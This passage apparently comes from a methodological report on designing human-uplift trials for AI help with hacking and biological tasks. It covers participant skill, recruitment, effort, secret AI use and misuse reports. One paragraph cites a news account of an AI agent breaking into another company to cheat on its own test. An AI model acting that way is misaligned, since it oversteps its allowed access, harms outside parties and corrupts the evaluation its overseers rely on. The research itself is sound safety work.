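### What reports of real misuse can add

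AI companies also publish accounts of attackers who used their models. These accounts could show how people divide the work when they aren't following a researcher's rules. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the user's requests and the agent's actions, so it may be able to tell whether the person chose the target and plan and left the execution to the AI, or asked for advice and did the work alone.

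Lin and colleagues point out that leading models solved about half or fewer of the tasks in several hacking benchmarks, yet Anthropic and OpenAI had reported successful misuse. Lin and colleagues think the benchmarks leave out important parts of real attacks. Repeated attempts could also explain the mismatch. An attacker who succeeds against 5% of targets can expect five successes from 100 attempts, and a report about those five would not include the 95 failures.

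Such reports have no comparison group and cover only the cases that a company noticed, so they are not experiments. Suppose an AI does most of the execution in 20 of 100 attacks. If the company detects half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, it will report 10 attacks executed mostly by AI and 8 others. The AI-executed attacks will make up 56% of the reported cases, although they are only 20% of all attacks.

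A company also sees only what happens on its own service. If an attacker made the plan on paper or with another company's model, the AI would appear to have had less human direction than it did. Counting actions can also understate human direction, because an agent may enter 95% of the commands in an operation while a person makes the two decisions that determine whether it succeeds.

Accidents are a different kind of evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (July 2026) described an agent that broke into another company to cheat on its test. The incident shows that an agent can choose a target by itself, but nobody was trying to misuse this one.

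One well-documented case of a person without hacking skills directing an agent through a real intrusion would still show that this is possible, even if novices had failed in trials. To estimate how often such people succeed, companies would have to publish failed attempts too, and record for each case who chose the target, who planned the attack, who carried it out and who checked the results.

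## How participants' skill, effort and recruitment distort the result

A trial that clearly separates the roles of person and AI can still lead researchers to the wrong bottleneck, because its participants may differ from real attackers in what they know, how hard they try and why they signed up. Much of what researchers know about these problems comes from people who have run such trials. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of them in the summer of 2025 and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The STREAM reporting standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, lists issues specific to chemical and biological trials, also drawn from interviews. Both works describe problems practitioners have met and remedies they suggest. Neither measures how far any one problem shifts a result, though simple arithmetic gives some idea.

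### Three kinds of skill

Participants can be skilled in three ways. They may know the subject, such as biology or hacking. They may have general ability, meaning they reason well and learn fast. Or they may be good at using AI, which means knowing what to ask, what to attach and when to doubt the reply. A student who knows no biology may be much better at using AI than a biology professor.

The mix of subject knowledge in a sample changes the average gain. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI raised completion of their easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical people. Their completion gains were generally not statistically significant, but suppose both figures are exactly right:

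- With 80% novices, the average gain is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 5 = 15.4 points
- With 20% novices, the average gain is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6 points

One sample can show twice the uplift of another even when the AI, the task and the effect on each kind of person are the same. Two trials that seem to disagree about an AI may differ only because they recruited different mixes of people.

The mix of participants can also change which part of the task looks like the bottleneck. In this invented example, novices mostly lack knowledge and technical people mostly fail at execution.

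| | Knowledge | Execution | Success | Gain if knowledge rises to 0.9 | Gain if execution rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 42 points | 6 points |
| Technical people | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 5 points | 32 points |
| Sample with 80% novices | | | 18% | 35 points | 11 points |
| Sample with 20% novices | | | 34% | 12 points | 27 points |

Researchers with the first sample would conclude that knowledge limits the task, while those with the second would conclude that execution does. A gain that differs a lot between skill groups is a warning sign of this problem. Researchers can address it by reporting each group separately, then weighting the groups to match the population of concern. Nobody knows what share of would-be attackers have technical training, but readers who have both groups' results can apply their own estimate.

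Skill can also differ between the arms by chance. Suppose researchers randomly assign 20 novices and 20 technical people to two arms of 20. About one time in three, one arm gets at least 12 of the technical people. If technical people succeed 50% of the time and novices 20%, a 12–8 split produces success rates of 38% and 32% even if the AI has no effect. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing separately within each skill group, which is called stratified randomization.

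General ability mostly affects the control group. Able people can work out a method from websites and videos, so AI advice adds less and lack of knowledge looks like less of an obstacle than it would be for most people. A high success rate without AI suggests this has happened, and researchers can check by giving everyone a reasoning test before the trial. Hong and colleagues did this and found no clear sign that the amount AI helped people with cell culture depended on their reasoning score, biology experience or AI experience. But all their participants were novices, and 153 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

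When participants are unskilled at using AI, its advice looks useless, and researchers may then conclude that execution is the problem. One sign of this is that the AI scores much higher alone than people do when they use it, as happened on some of Zhang and colleagues' biology tests. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a person from an AI company who expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same novice might succeed after six months of practice.

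As remedies, practitioners suggest recruiting people who already use AI well, training everyone before the trial, or measuring AI skill and adjusting for it in the analysis. Most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees thought that a trial meant to find the most an AI can do should have trained or experienced users. Training only the AI arm can inflate the measured uplift, because a lesson on asking biology questions also teaches some biology. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, the lesson alone raises this to 15%, and the AI adds another 10 points. The measured uplift would be 15 points, 5 of which came from the lesson. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training both arms and using generic examples.

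Some participants rely on AI too much. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees had seen people in the AI arm forget that they could also search the internet. The AI arm can then do worse than the control group on a step where a good video would have helped, and evaluators can again wrongly attribute the failure to execution. Search histories would reveal this problem, and reminding participants that they can use both tools may be enough to prevent it.

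### Stand-ins for real attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal hackers for trials, so they use students, professionals or subject experts as stand-ins. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities in the Boston area, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Participants had to be free every weekday for eight weeks, and most who joined were undergraduates.

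Such a sample could mislead in either direction. Students are used to learning from written material, so they may find methods that a typical untrained person would miss, which would make knowledge look like a smaller obstacle than it is. But the students worked no more than four hours a day and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might work ten hours a day for a year, so the trial may make execution look harder than it would be for them. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the first.

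Some organisations test only their own employees or people with a security clearance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that staff at AI companies may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people with clearances may know far more about the subject. People who already have the knowledge gain little from AI advice, so these trials can make advice look harmless and execution look like the bottleneck. Coworkers may also help one another. Reporting participants' education, subject background and AI experience lets readers spot a mismatch between participants and attackers. Recruiting from outside is the best remedy, and researchers who can't do that should limit their conclusions to people like those they tested.

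Experts are hard to recruit because their time is expensive. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students. In biology, Amazon's eligibility rules excluded specialists, and Anthropic's trials with trained biologists had at most about a dozen people per group. Readers can easily mistake an inconclusive result from so few people for evidence that AI doesn't help experts.

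One interviewee proposed using product launches instead. A company often gives a new tool to some offices or customers before others, and researchers can compare the two groups while the second waits. This works only if the order is unrelated to skill or enthusiasm. Researchers couldn't study an attack this way, but a large laboratory could give its scientists a new AI system in random order and measure their ordinary, harmless work. That would show, in a larger group than most trials include, whether AI helps trained people more with planning experiments or with carrying them out.

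### People who refuse to work without AI

As people come to depend on AI, researchers find it harder to recruit a control group. METR ran into this problem while studying programmers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The 16 developers expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

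METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because random assignment no longer covered the people and tasks that AI helps most.

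More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though the trial paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

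Suppose AI saves 80 of 100 developers 10% of their time and the other 20 developers 50%, for an average of 18%. If 15 of those 20 refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 85 falls to about 12%. Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most lowers the estimate in the same way. Unfinished tasks probably lower it further, because developers who finish only the easy tasks when working without AI will seem faster than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people may have declined for that reason.

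Trials of hazardous tasks face the same risk. Someone who uses AI every day may not want a 50% chance of spending eight weeks without it, and Hong and colleagues had to exclude anyone who refused random assignment. As more such people stay away, the sample shifts towards those who have the least practice with AI or expect the least from it. AI advice then looks weaker than it is, and execution looks more like the bottleneck. Researchers can detect this by asking everyone who declines why, and comparing their AI use with that of participants.

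METR is considering six other ways to measure the effect of AI on developers:

| Approach | What it would fix | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people accept working without AI | Can't show whether people finish long tasks |
| Fixed tasks | People can't hold tasks back | The tasks may differ from real work |
| Assigning people, not tasks, to AI or no AI | People can't choose tasks to suit the lottery | Refusals to join increase and the trial loses power |
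| Data on how people already use AI | Includes people who refuse to work without it | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires | Includes the same people | Depends on people's guesses about their own speed |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need for participants | Doesn't show what people add |

Most trials of hazardous tasks already use fixed tasks and assign each person to one arm for the whole study, so participants can't withhold tasks. But that design makes refusals to join a bigger problem. A role-split study should probably combine a short, well-paid trial of single steps with a longer trial that gives the control group free AI access once it ends. The promise of later access gives keen AI users a reason to accept random assignment.

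In the second METR trial, developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Any arm in which an AI does the execution will have this problem, so researchers should record the person's active time separately from the total elapsed time.

### Effort that looks like skill

Suppose each session in a laboratory gives a person a 5% chance of success, whether or not they have AI. Someone who gives up after 10 sessions has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who keeps going for 20 has a 64% chance:

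- 10 sessions: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%
- 20 sessions: 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If people without AI stop after 10 sessions and people with it stop after 20, the trial will find a gain of 24 points. The AI only kept people trying for longer and taught them nothing, but readers could easily conclude that it supplied missing knowledge.

A similar success rate per session in both arms suggests that AI raised the number of successes by increasing effort. In this example, 100 people without AI succeed 40 times in about 800 sessions, and 100 people with AI succeed 64 times in about 1,280, so both rates are 5%. This isn't proof in a real trial, because the people who give up may be less skilled than those who stay.

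The same mistake can make an agent look more skilled than a person. An agent doesn't get bored and can start again as soon as it fails, so it can make more attempts in the same time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a person who makes 10 attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and an agent that makes 60 succeeds 95% of the time. The person and the agent are equally good at each attempt, but the result suggests that human execution is the bottleneck. Researchers should report success after equal numbers of attempts as well as after equal amounts of time. The comparison by time still matters because a tool that allows 60 attempts in an afternoon is more dangerous than one that allows 10.

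Pay affects effort directly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a fair hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because the attackers who matter most are likely to be persistent. Hourly pay alone rewards people for turning up. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and gave a bonus for completing the protocol, which seems to reward staying to the end more than succeeding. If a success bonus persuades everyone in the example to work 20 sessions, both arms reach 64% and the false gain disappears. If the AI also raised the chance of success per session from 5% to 8%, the AI arm would reach 81%, and the 17-point gap would be a real gain in skill.

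Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give the control group a reason to use AI secretly. A bonus for reaching each milestone may be safer than one large prize for finishing, because less money depends on any single result. Researchers could also test the effect of bonuses by offering them to a random half of each arm. If bonuses raise success much more in the arm without AI than in the arm with it, the original gap between the arms was partly due to a difference in effort.

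A time limit can hide part of the AI's benefit. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five data scientists tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without AI. Work without AI took 2.11 times as long, but five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the three-hour limit, and none of the 25 with the agent did, so Nadgir and colleagues say the true gain in speed is probably larger.

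A hypothetical example shows how much larger the speedup from AI could be. Suppose 20 attempts without AI average 100 minutes and the other five are cut off at a 180-minute limit. The overall average is 116 minutes, or 2.1 times an average of 55 minutes with AI. If those five attempts would have needed 360 minutes each, the average is 152 minutes and the ratio is almost 2.8. If researchers measure success instead of time, a tight limit can exaggerate the benefit of AI, as it may have done in RAND's hacking trial. A cluster of attempts that end exactly at the limit is a sign of either problem. Researchers should choose a limit that few people reach in a pilot study, or report success at several time points.

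Dropout can distort the result if AI affects who leaves. A novice without AI may quit in frustration, while an equally weak novice with AI stays and fails. Among those who remain, AI then looks less helpful and execution looks harder. A difference in dropout between the groups is the obvious sign. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 12 people without AI and 13 with it left early or missed too many sessions, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. AI evidently didn't keep many people from leaving, though it may still have changed how hard participants worked.

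Even if equal numbers of people drop out of each arm, they may be different kinds of people, so researchers should compare the dropouts' pre-trial scores. Counting every dropout as a failure keeps the arms comparable, but the result then includes any gain from persistence.

An encouragement-only arm, like the one suggested for RAND's hacking trial, could use simple messages instead of a chatbot. Suppose 40% succeed with neither AI nor encouragement, 55% with encouragement and 70% with AI. Encouragement then accounts for up to 15 points of the AI's 30-point gain, and the other 15 probably come from the content of the AI's advice. Detecting the rise from 40% to 55% would take about 170 people per arm.

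The messages should arrive at fixed times, because someone who watches the work and says "that failed, try again" has taken over the checking role, and the arm no longer tests encouragement alone. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, since scheduled messages may motivate people less than a chatbot that answers at once. A cheaper option is to pay everyone for a fixed number of sessions and require them to attend.

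### Expectations, secret AI use and shared help

Other distortions arise because participants know which arm they are in, can access AI or contact one another, and may use a model that changes during the study.

| Problem | How it shifts the apparent bottleneck | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know whether they have AI | Extra effort with AI looks like extra knowledge | The arms already differ in confidence before work starts | Neutral instructions and a record of what people expect |
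| Controls use AI secretly | Advice looks useless, so execution gets the blame | Controls' work improves suddenly between sessions | Locked devices, monitoring and an amnesty |
| People help one another | Advice looks useless if it reaches the controls | Successes and unusual mistakes cluster in one session | Separate rooms and schedules |
| The model changes | Whichever role researchers test later looks more important | Results change on one date in the AI arm only | A fixed model version and arms that run at the same time |

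Expectations can also make AI look less useful than it is. People with AI may put in less effort because they expect to rely on it, while people without it may work harder to prove they can manage.

The risk is greater when participants want a particular result. All five data scientists in Nadgir and colleagues' study co-wrote the paper. The agent finished 19 of its 25 attempts without human help beyond setting it up, so the scientists' hopes could have affected the work without AI much more than the work with it. Someone who expected AI to win might unconsciously have worked more slowly without it. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge the problem and published detailed logs of both kinds of session, so outsiders can look for unexplained delays. Recruiting people with no stake in the result would be better.

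Secret AI use is a bigger problem than cheating in most medical trials. As one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues banned homework and allowed access to the study's devices only during sessions, but participants could still use AI on their own phones in the evening.

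Removing people who admit to cheating can create a new bias. Suppose a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, and these people are so motivated that 13% of them would have succeeded without it, compared with 3% of the rest. Without AI, 5% of the whole control group would have succeeded. If researchers remove the cheaters, the measured rate drops to 3%, and the AI looks 2 percentage points more helpful than it is.

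A better approach is to keep everyone in the main analysis and then correct for those who broke the rules. If everyone in the AI arm uses AI and 20% of the controls do, the arms differ in AI use by 80 percentage points. Dividing a measured gain of 32 points by 0.8 gives 40 points, which estimates the gain for people who follow the rules. This estimate depends on honest reports of how many people didn't.

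Participants who help each other can spread AI advice to the control group even when nobody in that group uses an AI. Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate spaces, which makes this less likely. Participants who share answers within an arm tend to succeed or fail together, so their results provide less independent evidence. Suppose 150 people work in groups of 10, and the correlation between the results of people in the same group is 0.1. The trial is then about as informative as one with 150 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 79 independent people. An analysis that ignores this correlation will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

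Shared equipment can link people's results in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of one participant who contaminates a laboratory hood and spoils the samples of everyone who uses it afterwards. Good advice can't prevent that failure, so execution looks harder than it would for someone working alone. Logging who used which equipment, and when, would reveal the pattern.

A change in the model distorts the result more if people start at different times or only some get the update, because participants in the same arm then receive different treatments. The problem is worst when the model changes between tests of two roles, as it did between RAND's trial and its retest. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to one fixed version for the whole study. Without such a guarantee, researchers can give the model the same questions every morning and watch for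 a sudden change in its answers or refusals.

### Whether to test novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to test. Those who prefer to test experts argue that experts benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a novice can finish a dangerous task with AI, trained people may have had useful help for years, in which case a safety rule triggered only by novices' success would take effect too late.

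Two past attacks give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training. The FBI concluded that a biodefence scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. People like these may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which an AI could supply.

The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could, and a country has 100 million adults without relevant training and 100,000 with it. That country would have about 100 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.1 dangerous experts. The two groups would pose the same risk only if a dangerous expert were 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice. That could be true if almost no novice can succeed, but it becomes less likely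 as AI helps novices more. The calculation assumes that training doesn't affect people's intentions.

Novices are easier to study too. Researchers can define them with a simple rule, such as no more than two weeks of laboratory experience, and find enough of them to fill both arms of a trial. Experts vary so much that a trial of them needs either a large sample or a crossover design. METR notes that Active Site's trial provided a baseline for novices' abilities, which had been a major point of disagreement. There is no comparable baseline for experts.

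The two sides partly mean different things by "uplift". Experts will usually be the first to reach a dangerous level of ability because they start closer to it. Novices may still gain more from the same AI, as they seemed to in RAND's hacking trial. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 23% and experts' from 60% to 65%, novices have the larger uplift even though experts still succeed more often. A company that wants early warning of what anyone can do with its model should watch the experts' success rate. A government that wants to know how many more people could succeed needs to know the novices' gain as well.

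Trials with experts give earlier warning for some types of task than for others. In laboratory work, novices may stay well behind experts for some time because they lack hands-on skill. In hacking, the person's skill matters less when an AI agent carries out the task, as in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, so novices may catch up within months.

The next laboratory trial would benefit most from adding people with partial training, such as biology graduates who have never done the task. They are easier to recruit than specialists and can already handle basic equipment. They may also get stuck at the gaps in knowledge that AI fills best. If AI raises their success much more than that of complete novices, a lack of hands-on skill is probably holding the novices back. Researchers would then know to watch trained people most closely as the models' advice improves.
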